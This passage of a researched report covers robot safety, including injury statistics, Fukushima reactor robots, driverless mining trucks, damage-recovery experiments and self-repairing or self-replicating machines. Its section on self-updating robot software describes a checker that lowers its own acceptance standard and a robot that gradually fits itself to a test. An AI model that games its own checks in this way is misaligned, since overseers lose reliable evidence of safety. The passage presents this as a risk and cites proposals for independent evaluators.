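It also found that US areas with more robots had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems. Dinerstein, in *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*, reports that the researchers suggest a shift from manufacturing to service jobs as a possible reason, and that they found no effect on more severe injuries. In Germany, robots reduced physically intensive work by 4 percent and disability by 5 percent, with no significant effect on mental health.

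De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, studied European manufacturing from 2011 to 2019. The sample covered 15 industries in 18 countries, according to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank. A simple comparison could mislead, because an industry with many accidents may buy robots for that reason. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how many robots an industry buys but should not affect injuries in any other way. They found that a 10 percent increase in robot adoption reduced injuries by 1.96 percent and deaths by 0.066 percent.

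Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports that the European benefits appeared only in high-tech sectors and in some countries, which it calls well protected. It attributes the improvement partly to modern equipment, better ergonomics and training. A company that buys a robot without making the other changes may therefore see less benefit.

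The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on injuries. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an article from the robot industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, also describes a study of European industries from 2011 to 2019. The study links growth in robot use to a 4.3 percent fall in the death rate and a 3.2 percent fall in the injury rate, after accounting for changes in employment. Deaths fell more than injuries in this study but far less than injuries in the other set of results. The percentages may refer to different amounts of robot growth, but that would not explain this difference.

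The benefits may also take time to appear. Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after industries introduced robots, then fell as safety regulation took effect. A new kind of machine could also raise injury rates at first, even if it eventually makes the work safer.

### The dispute over robotic warehouses

Warehouse robots may reduce some injuries and increase others. Safety statistics often focus on injuries that keep people off work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), which reports research by Greenwood and colleagues, argues that this focus can miss chronic injuries from repetitive movements, because people with these injuries may keep working in pain.

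Suppose a warehouse has 10 injuries a year that cause workers to miss work and 20 that do not. After robots arrive, it has 5 of the first kind and 30 of the second. Lost-time injuries have halved while total injuries have risen from 30 to 35, so the company and its critics can each cite an accurate figure. Neither figure alone shows whether workers are better off, which depends on how serious and lasting the injuries that cause no lost time are.

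The economic studies mostly concern factories, so they do not settle the matter. The Ohio claims are even less useful. Only 4 of the 1,076 came from transportation, warehousing and utilities, and the largest warehouse companies may insure themselves. A keyword search would also tend to miss a shoulder worn out by keeping pace with robots, because the claim may not mention the robots. Employers could track this kind of harm by reporting all injuries, including those that required no time off, and recording how fast people had to work.

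### Taking people out of maintenance

Keeping people away from robots during maintenance would have prevented a large share of the recorded accidents. Maintenance accounts for at least 59 percent of the US deaths and 43 percent of the Korean accidents. Some of the Korean accidents during operation also involved clearing material or dealing with faults. The Ohio study does not give a comparable share. Industrial machinery mechanics filed only 5 percent of its claims, but the occupation is unknown in another 22 percent, and machine operators also clear jams.

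In most of the US maintenance deaths where the task is known, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A robot that could clean its own sensor might therefore keep people out of danger more often than one that could replace a broken motor. Self-repair could also prevent some strains and falls like those in the Ohio data, if mechanics no longer had to lift heavy parts or climb on the machine. People would still have to install the robot and deal with the faults it couldn't fix.

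None of these studies identifies a self-repairing machine, so the maintenance share shows how much danger such a machine might remove, but not how much it would add. Suppose self-repair means people enter a robot's work area 80 percent less often. If each remaining visit is five times as dangerous, perhaps because of unexpected restarts, the expected number of deaths stays the same. Tests of these machines should therefore record how often people go in, how long they stay, and how many get hurt.

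## Robots that fail where people cannot go

A technician can walk up to a broken factory robot once its power is locked out, but not to one inside a damaged nuclear reactor. Engineers therefore have to decide before each mission how the robot will get out if something breaks, or how the next robot will get past it. A stalled driverless truck in a mine is easier to reach, but walking up to it can be more dangerous than the fault that stopped it.

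### Robots lost at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Unmanned construction machines and robots from the United States and Sweden scouted and cleared rubble outside the buildings, according to *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident*. Quince, a small Japanese robot on tracks, went inside. Its missions included dust sampling in Unit 2 in June 2011 and a survey of Unit 3 that August, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Quince trailed a communication cable, and the operator's screen showed how much cable it had let out. In October 2011 the cable failed inside Unit 2, and TEPCO had to leave the robot there.

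Fortune (2013) reported that some of the donated American robots also went missing, and that people did some of the most dangerous jobs instead. A local councillor described untrained casual labourers scooping up highly radioactive water with dustpans and running in and out to shorten their exposure.

In April 2015 TEPCO sent two 60-centimetre robots into Unit 1. Each could straighten to crawl through a pipe and then bend into a C shape to drive. One got stuck after about 10 metres, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). The other completed its mission, but radiation damaged its camera and TEPCO abandoned it too. Fortune (2016) counted five robots that had failed to return from the reactors by March 2016.

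The best-known loss came in 2017, when Toshiba's Scorpion robot entered Unit 2 to look for melted fuel. The Guardian's *Dying robots and failing hope* (2017) describes how lumps of debris stopped it two hours into a ten-hour mission. BloombergNEF reported that it was 3 metres short of a grate from which it could have looked down at the suspected fuel. The engineers cut its cable by remote control and left it behind.

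Radiation disabled only one of the four robots described here, though it gets much of the blame for these losses. Even that case is uncertain, because BloombergNEF writes that TEPCO abandoned what seems to be the same robot after it had found no fuel in six days. A failed cable, a gap in the floor and a pile of debris stopped the other three. Better shielding would not have helped the robot that got stuck in a grating. After that failure, TEPCO said it would fit future robots with a laser to check for obstacles and openings, according to CIO.

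Each lost robot was slow to replace. TEPCO's head of decommissioning said that every robot had to be custom-built for its building and took two years to prepare, according to Langley's *The robots of Fukushima have 'died'*.

### Fuel debris in 2026

The three reactors contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds by October 2026, according to *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (Jiji Press, 2026). That is about one billionth of the total.

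Inspection has gone better than debris removal. In March 2026 TEPCO flew small drones inside Unit 3's containment 21 times and used the video to build a 3D map. The map shows a hole up to 3 metres wide in the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). TEPCO thinks melted fuel burned through the steel and plans to remove debris through the hole.

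On 2 October 2026 a robotic arm entered Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi. The arm is 22 metres long and its work should take about half a year, according to Jin (2026) in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»*. It will cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water jets and collect images. TEPCO expects to start removing debris with it in 2027, but probably only several grams.

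Large-scale removal at Unit 3 is planned for fiscal 2037, according to 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The official target for finishing the whole clean-up is 2051, which Nikkei Asian Review's *Fukushima plant’s treated water stores fall just 7% despite sea releases* (2026) describes as in doubt. Removing all 880 tons in those 14 years would require machines to take out about 63 tons a year, or 170 kilograms every day. The equipment would have to run for years, not just survive a ten-hour visit, and something would have to maintain it.

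Remote work is more routine where the surroundings are intact. In June 2026 TEPCO began lifting fuel assemblies out of Unit 2's storage pool with a remotely controlled crane. Radiation beside the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). A worker there would receive 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit in international guidance, in four to seven hours.

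The Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, has used remote handling since the late 1990s. Operators used a two-armed manipulator on a long boom to replace parts inside its radioactive vessel. The boom could carry the manipulator back out for technicians to repair. The experiment's designers had planned for remote maintenance from the start, whereas the robots at Fukushima had to find their way through wreckage.

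### Driverless trucks in mines

Mines provide a much larger record. About 1,070 driverless haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). Some weigh hundreds of tonnes when loaded.

The control system keeps driverless trucks apart by reserving a stretch of road for each one. Vehicles with human drivers broadcast their positions and carry a screen that shows the trucks' planned paths. The system draws a virtual safety bubble around each of these vehicles, and a truck brakes if the bubble crosses its path. Trucks also carry sensors that detect obstacles. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends controlling who enters the trucks' area and considering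 separate roads for light vehicles.

These protections depend on the people in the area knowing what the trucks will do. In August 2014 a control room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round towards an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path, but did not realise that the truck would turn in front of the cart. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists poor procedures for changing roads in the control system among the causes.

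Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 official summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of the incidents, a vehicle with a human driver entered the driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision.

Another ten involved wet roads. Trucks cannot detect that a road is slippery, so people have to tell the system to slow them down. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not have been the best response once a truck was sliding. In March 2019, two driverless trucks lost traction and collided after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) reports that during one week in June 2026, two empty trucks slid and spun 180 degrees, and a third truck stopped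 about 3 metres from a light vehicle that had entered its path.

### Are they safer than human drivers?

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared incident rates at one Western Australian mine as it changed from trucks with drivers to driverless trucks. Trucks with drivers had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11 percent fewer.

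Even that gap may come from counting injuries to drivers, which can't happen in an empty cab. These injuries, such as sore backs from rough roads, made up 136 of the 566 incidents involving trucks with drivers. Leaving them out lowers the rate for those trucks to about 735 (968 × 430 ÷ 566), which is below the driverless rate. Mishaps with driverless trucks at this mine therefore involved fewer people but were not clearly less frequent.

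Burgess-Limerick and colleagues take a more favourable view of the same mine because its overall incident rate fell by more than 90 percent over the period. Replacing drivers cannot explain a fall of that size if driverless trucks averaged only 11 percent fewer incidents. The system may have improved greatly with experience, or reporting may have changed. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had filed many driverless-truck incidents under financial losses instead of safety, so a search of safety records alone would have missed them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite the mining company Rio Tinto, which reports about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites.

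Removing the driver still matters a great deal when a crash is severe. In August 2018 a man died after losing control of a fully loaded truck on a downhill ramp, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. A driverless truck would have had nobody in the cab. Driverless trucks also remove the risk of a driver falling asleep. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), Queensland mines reported 25 serious incidents in the first eight months of 2023 in which heavy equipment collided or moved unexpectedly and the report mentioned a microsleep. Most of the workers involved were driving dump trucks.

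### When the link drops

A driverless truck stops when it loses its connection, but it can be dangerous when it starts again.

In December 2019 a communications trailer failed at a Western Australian mine. Two trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the system was holding a safety bubble around those vehicles. The trucks were still connected, but staff believed both had lost contact and sent two workers to drive them away by hand. Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the system. Deactivating the last one removed the bubble, and the trucks resumed their previous orders just as the workers were about to climb aboard. The horns sounded twice. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

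*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state regulator DMIRS, explains that the trucks were in "exception" mode, which was unsafe to approach, not "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed the difference, but the workers did not notice them. Sato listed the same mistake as one reason people enter a factory robot's reach.

A similar restart damaged an excavator in Queensland in August 2023. After communications failed, the excavator's operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. The link came back while he was returning, and a truck that had been waiting to be loaded reversed into the machine. He was unhurt. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as Goonyella and quotes the chief inspector of coal mines as saying that none of the equipment was defective. The inspectorate asked other mines to consider whether operators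 should have to confirm by radio that they are ready before trucks restart. This requirement would have protected the operator, provided the trucks also stayed still if nobody answered.

Stopping is impractical for a machine that is out of contact most of the time. Radio barely travels through seawater, so a research submarine without a cable relies on slow sound signals or has no link at all, and it has to follow instructions loaded before the dive. If it detects a serious fault, it commonly drops a weight and floats to the surface, where a ship can find it. Under an ice shelf, this would leave it pressed against the underside of the ice. A better rule there is to turn back towards open water while the vehicle still has power and can navigate. In 2005 a British research submarine, Autosub2, became trapped under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica, and its operators never recovered it.

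Turning back can also go wrong. A robot that has pulled its cable round several corners may tighten a snag by reversing, and a rover whose navigation has failed may drive off a ledge on the way home. Continuing is reasonable in empty water but not on a road that people use, because the lost message may have been an order to stop. Stopping can cause problems inside a reactor, where the robot keeps absorbing radiation and may block the only route. A machine may also need different responses at different stages of a trip. A submarine could float up during the first kilometre, then turn back once it is under the ice.

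### Getting the machine back

A cable can carry power and signals where radio fails, and a strong one can also pull a machine out. It can also snag, a risk Quince's operators had to consider whenever they let out more of it. Cutting the cable remotely, as engineers did with Scorpion, abandons the robot but may let them pull out the loose cable and use the entrance again.

Another robot can sometimes rescue one that fails. An operator at Fukushima wrote in a blog that robots work best in pairs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*. One can relay radio signals so the other can go further, or help if the other gets stuck. Pairing is more useful against snags than against radiation. If the rescuer has the same camera as the robot it is fetching, and waits beside it for as long, it will probably fail in the same way. A rescuer with different electronics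 would be less exposed to this shared weakness.

The rescuer also needs something to hold, and the broken robot must be able to move. A tow hook is little use if the robot's brakes lock when the power fails. Locking is the safe choice for a loaded truck on a slope, but a small robot in a level corridor would be easier to recover if its wheels turned freely. Designers can get both with brakes that lock by default and a release that another machine can pull. Similarly, an arm like the one in Unit 2 could block the opening if its joints seized while it was extended. It would need joints that can fold when pulled, or a motor outside the vessel that can retract it.

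Recovering a stopped machine can also cause accidents. In October 2018 a worker went to collect a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp in Western Australia, restarted it and drove into the path of a passing truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that the restarted truck's location system had not yet begun broadcasting, and the driver had no indication of this in the cab. Every component had worked as intended. After the 2019 near miss, DMIRS recommended that mines consider driving stalled trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to climb aboard.

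### Why these places create a demand for self-repair

If every replacement takes two years to build, a robot that can fix a small fault on the spot is very useful. It also spares people who might otherwise have to go in and clean up by hand. But the losses at Fukushima suggest that repair would solve only part of the problem. One of the 2015 robots might have kept working if it had carried a spare camera, and Quince might have been saved if it could have reconnected its cable. The other 2015 robot and Scorpion were stuck, and spare parts would not have freed them. They needed another way to move, or the ability to shed whatever was caught.

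Radiation in a reactor can also damage spare parts before they are used. A robot could carry its spare camera in a shielded box, but the shielding would make the robot heavier and harder to tow. Keeping the spares outside the reactor avoids this, but then another machine has to deliver them along a route that may be blocked.

Restarting a robot after a repair is less dangerous in places people cannot go, such as under a melted reactor, than in a factory or a mine, because nobody is near it. The robot can test a repaired joint without first checking for people, although it could still get stuck and block the only way out. Once it returns to the entrance for maintenance, it needs the same precautions against restarting as a factory robot.

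## Experiments with robots that repair or change themselves

Laboratory robots can recover from serious damage, such as a missing leg, in a few seconds to a couple of minutes. Most adapt by moving differently rather than repairing the broken part. Robots that replace their own parts are less advanced, and people still control some of the most ambitious ones manually. Experimenters usually measure whether the robot works again, not whether people can safely stand near it.

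### Rebuilding a model of the body

Many robots plan their movements using a model of their own body, including each limb's length and how the joints connect. When a leg breaks, the model no longer matches the robot. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that could correct its model by testing itself.

The robot first makes a movement and records how its body tilts. Its software generates 15 candidate bodies that could explain the readings, then looks for the movement for which their predictions differ most. For example, if some candidates have a short left leg and others don't, a useful test would tip only the first group to the left. After 16 movements, the software takes the most accurate candidate and works out in simulation how that body could walk.

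In 30 runs with the intact robot, this method found the right arrangement of limbs 13 times. Two versions that chose movements at random found it 7 and 8 times. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the software estimated its length with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. The robot moved forward again with a new gait.

An error of that size may not matter for a robot moving across a laboratory floor, but it could make a robot arm hit something. Disagreement among the candidate models had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the actual error, so it would give only a weak warning of a bad model.

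Later robots used cameras and neural networks for the same purpose. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot that compares the movement its model predicts with the movement its camera shows. When the researchers fitted a damaged hind leg, the two stopped matching, and the software retrained the model until they matched again. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) applies a similar method to a damaged arm, using 10 to 10,000 new measurements. That model predicts the arm's shape and position but would not show whether a bent joint can still hold its usual load.

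### Searching a stored map of gaits

A damaged robot can also search for a behavior that works without first diagnosing the damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a simulation of an intact six-legged robot to map about 13,000 gaits before any damage occurred. The map sorts the gaits by how long each leg spends on the ground and includes a predicted speed for each gait.

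When the robot slows down unexpectedly, it tries the most promising gait and measures its speed with an onboard camera. The software then corrects the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, other gaits that rely on that leg also move down the ranking. The search ends when a tested gait reaches more than 90 percent of the highest speed predicted for any gait.

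The team compared the results with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. These are the median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg tip | 0.12 | 0.30 |

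The robot overcame the four kinds of damage in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. It regained 53 to 75 percent of its best undamaged speed, or 71 to 100 percent of the standard gait's speed. The same method let an eight-jointed arm drop a ball into a bin despite 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually in under 30 seconds.

The makeshift repair is especially relevant to safety because software written for the original robot no longer suited the repaired one. The robot had six usable legs again, but with the standard gait it moved at only half its normal speed.

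A minute of trial and error is acceptable for a walking robot that can stand still, but *When Your Robot Breaks* (2019) points out that 66 seconds is far too slow for an aircraft. The trials can also cause more damage. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot learning to crawl with locked or misaligned joints. With the original search method, about 29 in 30 trials exceeded a safety limit. A version that also predicted whether each movement would exceed the limit cut this to fewer than 10 in 30 for three kinds of damage and 14 in 30 for the fourth.

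That is a large improvement, but the limit concerned contact forces on the robot itself, so a movement that stayed within it could still have knocked somebody over.

### Recovery within seconds

The fastest recoveries now come from controllers that adapt to damage without diagnosing it or searching a map. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one neural network in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The network adjusts its commands according to how the body responds, and it stores many seconds of recent movement, while earlier controllers typically stored a fraction of a second.

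When the team locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then walked on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. They also cut off a robot's lower legs. At first it stepped on the spot, but after 7 or 8 seconds it began swinging its thighs widely and walked on what remained of its legs. (A caption in the paper gives "tens of seconds" for this test.) In a harder test, a two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

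These demonstrations on real machines show what is possible, but without success rates they give little evidence of how often the methods work. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) also reports recovery on a real six-legged robot with missing legs, but leaves partly damaged legs for future work.

A gait that looks good in a one-second trial may not keep working. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addressed this problem using a simulated six-legged robot with a missing leg, a broken leg or locked joints. The software first learned from longer runs how gaits change over time, then used those records to interpret 0.75-second trials. Its final gaits scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than those of a method modelled on the earlier map search, and the share of nearly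 useless gaits was 28 percentage points lower.

Scores remained low after amputation and fracture. Averaged over the whole recovery period, the method was not clearly better than keeping the old gait, because the robot spent time on poor trials. A damaged robot a few steps from an exit might therefore do just as well to leave using its old gait. Even the final test lasted only 3 seconds, so it gives little evidence of how the robot would perform during a shift inside a reactor.

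### Replacing parts and rearranging modules

Robots built from identical modules can, in principle, replace a faulty module with another. Freitas and Merkle mention one such robot, Fractum, a Japanese machine from the 1990s whose developers claimed the first self-repair with more than ten modules.

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow and repair themselves with parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The modules are motorised bars that have magnets at both ends and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. In one test, a triangle of three bars absorbed a second three-bar robot and folded itself into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick, which made it 66.5 percent faster on a slope.

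The team tested two kinds of repair. They first let robots crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge so that the magnets came apart on landing. Robots of three shapes reassembled themselves, but several attempts failed, some with bars rolling away down the ramp. In the other test, the pyramid had to replace its walking stick. It latched onto a spare bar, released the old one, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the spare. It was moving again after about six minutes.

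An operator controlled every physical test from a keyboard, and the pyramid needed a slope to pick up the spare. The old bar also still had working motors, which a bar needs to pull in its magnets and let go. It does this on command or when its battery runs low. A bar with a jammed motor would presumably stay attached. In a workplace, a released bar would also need somewhere safe to go, since the one in the test rolled downhill.

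Commercial robots can already change their own batteries, which is a simpler kind of replacement. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech introduced Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot that swaps a spent battery for a charged one in about three minutes while a second battery keeps it running. A technician who removes one battery therefore has not cut the robot's power, so lockout would have to cover both batteries and prevent the robot from fetching another.

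Some repairs need new software settings as well as new material. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic wrist built from six flexible plastic tubes with lattice walls. A camera inside the wrist tracks how it deforms, and software uses this to estimate the forces on it. The researchers cut the tubes, burned them and glued some back together.

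The software starts with 30 typical damage states, learned from tubes that people had cut or burned. After new damage, it finds the mixture of those states that best matches about a minute of measurements. In one task, an arm used the wrist to feel its way along a curved surface. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. With one tube burned and another cut, the wrist failed before the end, but after adaptation it again stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path, averaged over three trials.

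The team needed an external force sensor and motion-tracking cameras for most of these measurements. A robot in the field might be able to use a known weight instead. Either way, it needs a reference that the damage has not affected.

### Faults that adaptation can hide

A robot that compensates well for damage may look healthy. Suppose an arm's shoulder joint weakens and the controller compensates by using the elbow more. The arm still completes its work on time, so nobody calls a technician. If the shoulder brake is failing too, the first visible sign could be an emergency stop that takes too long. The elbow also carries more load and may wear out sooner.

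A robot could reduce this risk by reporting how much it is compensating, even when its output is normal. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for safety filters, which block or alter dangerous commands. They want logs to record both the command the software proposed and the one the robot carried out, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe controller.

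The recovery experiments measured speed, accuracy and stability over short periods and did not test for this kind of hidden wear. A useful test would run an adapted robot until the next part failed and compare the result with that of an undamaged robot.

Experiments have also not measured harm to bystanders. A robot is least predictable just after damage, when it may tip over or try movements that nobody has seen before. Experimenters could put a dummy with force sensors beside the damaged robot and record how far each limb reaches, how hard it hits and where the robot falls. Until such tests exist, a damaged robot should relearn to move only in an empty area.

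### Robots that update their own software

A robot can learn a new gait after losing a leg. Some robots also keep changes to their software for later tasks. Zhou and colleagues divide such a robot into a task-execution system and an improvement procedure. The task-execution system does the work and includes the learned models, saved skills and control code. The improvement procedure proposes changes, trains the models and checks which changes to keep.

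When a robot arm saves a better way to grip a cup, it updates the system that performs the task. It updates its improvement procedure if it also changes how it chooses practice attempts or how many times a new grip must succeed before being approved.

The checker is part of the improvement procedure, so it could end up judging changes to itself. Suppose it accepts a new grip only after 19 successes in 20 trials, and the software proposes lowering the requirement to 15. More grips would pass, so the change would look like a success under the new standard, even though the arm would be worse at rejecting bad grips.

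Zhou and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator with tests that the robot cannot read, train on or alter. The evaluator compares the robots produced using the old checker with those produced using the new one. The robot also cannot change the safety rules. Even an outside test becomes less useful if the robot keeps using the scores to choose its next update, because it can gradually fit itself to the test. The evaluator then needs new tests or a statistical correction.

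Zhou and colleagues define full recursive self-improvement as a robot improving its own way of improving, with each new procedure producing better results than the last. Showing this requires comparing the procedures from the same starting robot and experience, with the same budget, across several tasks. They found no system in the literature that had demonstrated this. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found no physical study that had isolated a gain from recursion. The closest work includes ENPIRE, in which AI agents rewrite the code that trains a robot. Its pin-insertion experiment trained and tested the robot on the same task, so it did not show that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

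Even ordinary updates raise safety problems, because small risks add up. If each update has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a dangerous event, 100 updates have at most a 1 in 10 chance of causing at least one. This calculation works only if the limit for each update remains true as the robot changes. Rejected updates count toward the total if the robot tried them, since the trials themselves carried risk. Luo and colleagues note that restoring the old software does not repair physical damage.

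### An arm fits a heavier gripper

Suppose a robot arm replaces its broken gripper with a spare that is 4 kilograms heavier and 8 centimetres longer. A simplified calculation treats the moving arm as a 10-kilogram mass with the old gripper and a 14-kilogram mass with the new one. The arm travels horizontally at 1 metre a second, and its brakes apply a steady force of 50 newtons.

- Old braking distance: 10 × 1² ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.10 metres
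- New braking distance: 14 × 1² ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.14 metres

If the controller takes a tenth of a second to react, the arm travels another 10 centimetres first, so the total rises from 20 to 24 centimetres. With the longer gripper pointing forward, the tip can end up 12 centimetres nearer the fence than before.

The arm also hits harder. If it strikes something springy, the peak force rises with the square root of the moving mass, in this case by about 18 percent. Running 15 percent slower would offset both this increase and the longer braking distance. Even at that speed, the arm could swing the new gripper into a post that the software predicts it will miss, because the collision model, the software's map of the arm's shape, still contains the shorter gripper.

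Contact detection may fail as well. Some arms detect a person by comparing the effort of their motors with the effort that a model predicts. The extra 4 kilograms pull down with about 39 newtons that the model doesn't include. Suppose the arm stops when the difference between the measured and predicted force reaches 50 newtons. If it comes down on someone's hand and the hand pushes back with 80 newtons, the extra weight cancels 39 of them, so the software registers 41 newtons and the arm keeps pressing. A controller that had learned the gripper's weight would avoid this error, but one that was still learning it might count the hand as part of the load.

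Zhou and colleagues recommend assessing the controller, sensing, monitors and backup systems together after a change. Before this arm moves at full speed, someone would need to check:

- **Gripper:** the part number, bolts and connectors, and the measured mass, balance and dimensions
- **Sensors:** their calibration, and whether the longer gripper blocks a camera or scanner
- **Motors and brakes:** whether they can hold and stop the heaviest load at full reach, including after a power cut
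- **Stopping distance:** the measured distance compared with the position of the fence and scanners
- **Contact force:** the force at the new gripper's edges and corners, with and without a load
- **Collision model:** the new shape in every position the arm will use
- **Control timing:** whether the heavier arm responds late or starts to oscillate
- **Contact detector:** false alarms and missed contacts with the new weight
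- **Backup controller:** whether it can take over during a movement and bring the arm to its safe state
- **Saved skills:** whether grips learned with the old gripper still work

After its gripper is replaced, the arm could do some of the checks itself. It could weigh the new gripper by holding it still in several positions, then test its brakes at low speed in an empty area. At 250 millimetres a second, the arm's speed limit while a programmer is inside the fence, the braking distance in this example is less than 1 centimetre. Something outside the arm should confirm the results, because replacing the gripper may have disturbed the sensors the arm uses to measure itself. A simulation can help find problems but cannot replace tests on the actual arm.

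Some earlier evidence remains valid. The wiring of the gate interlock doesn't depend on the gripper's weight, for example, so there is little reason to retest it. Zhou and colleagues favour selective checking because repeating every test after every change could take too many trials and cause harm. They also treat keeping an update and permitting its use as separate decisions. The arm could keep the new gripper and its settings but stay limited to low speed until the checks are complete.

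### Repairs that restore the tested machine

A repair restores a machine's certified condition if the machine again has the properties that inspectors originally tested. Replacing a battery with an identical one can do this, as long as the robot confirms that the battery is the right one and is properly connected. An identical gripper would still need its fixings and calibration checked, but most of the list above would no longer apply. A robot that walks on its thighs, or a large robot assembled from two smaller ones, is untested in that form even if it works well.

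A repaired part may not return to its original condition, even when every piece is back in place. Avtges and colleagues measured the stiffness of five plastic tubes when new, after being cut and after being repaired with glue. The new tubes ranged from 0.33 to 0.36 newtons per millimetre. The repaired tubes ranged from 0.30 to 0.39, and only two of the five fell within the original range. Three were stiffer than when new and two were softer.

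Whether those repairs restored a certified condition would depend on what the inspectors had tested. If they had approved the wrist only for stiffnesses between 0.33 and 0.36, three of the repaired tubes would need new tests. If they had approved the range from 0.30 to 0.40, all five would pass on stiffness, though the glue would still need a strength test. Manufacturers could therefore make self-repair easier to approve by testing a range of conditions in advance, such as an arm with its lightest and heaviest permitted grippers.

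## How much of itself a machine can build today

Robots that repair or copy themselves need a supply of parts. Several laboratory machines have assembled copies of themselves from ready-made modules, and a desktop printer can make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. None of these machines makes its own motors or chips. Some companies use robots to help build robots, and their factories already pose a safety problem because one mistake can end up in thousands of machines.

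### Copies assembled from ready-made parts

Hod Lipson, whose laboratories produced two of the machines described here, regards self-replication as a matter of degree, according to The Engineer. In this view, a machine is more self-replicating if it can copy itself from simple parts, in ordinary surroundings and without help.

The simplest example has no motor. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose designed two kinds of wooden block with interlocking edges (described in Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011, *RepRap*). Loose blocks in a shaking tray don't join by themselves, but if the tray also contains a linked pair, the pair tilts the blocks it bumps into so that they hook together in the same arrangement. Each new pair can do the same to other loose blocks, so copying continues until the loose blocks run out or the shaking stops.

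Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, built robots from powered cubes. Each cube has electromagnets on its faces and two halves that swivel against each other, so a stack of four can bend like an arm, pick up more cubes and stack them into a second robot. This took about two and a half minutes, according to the paper's caption, quoted by pmokeefe (2005) in *Robotics*. People only had to refill the two places where the robot collected cubes. But the robot drew its power from contacts in the table, so lifting it off would have cut off both its power and its supply of parts.

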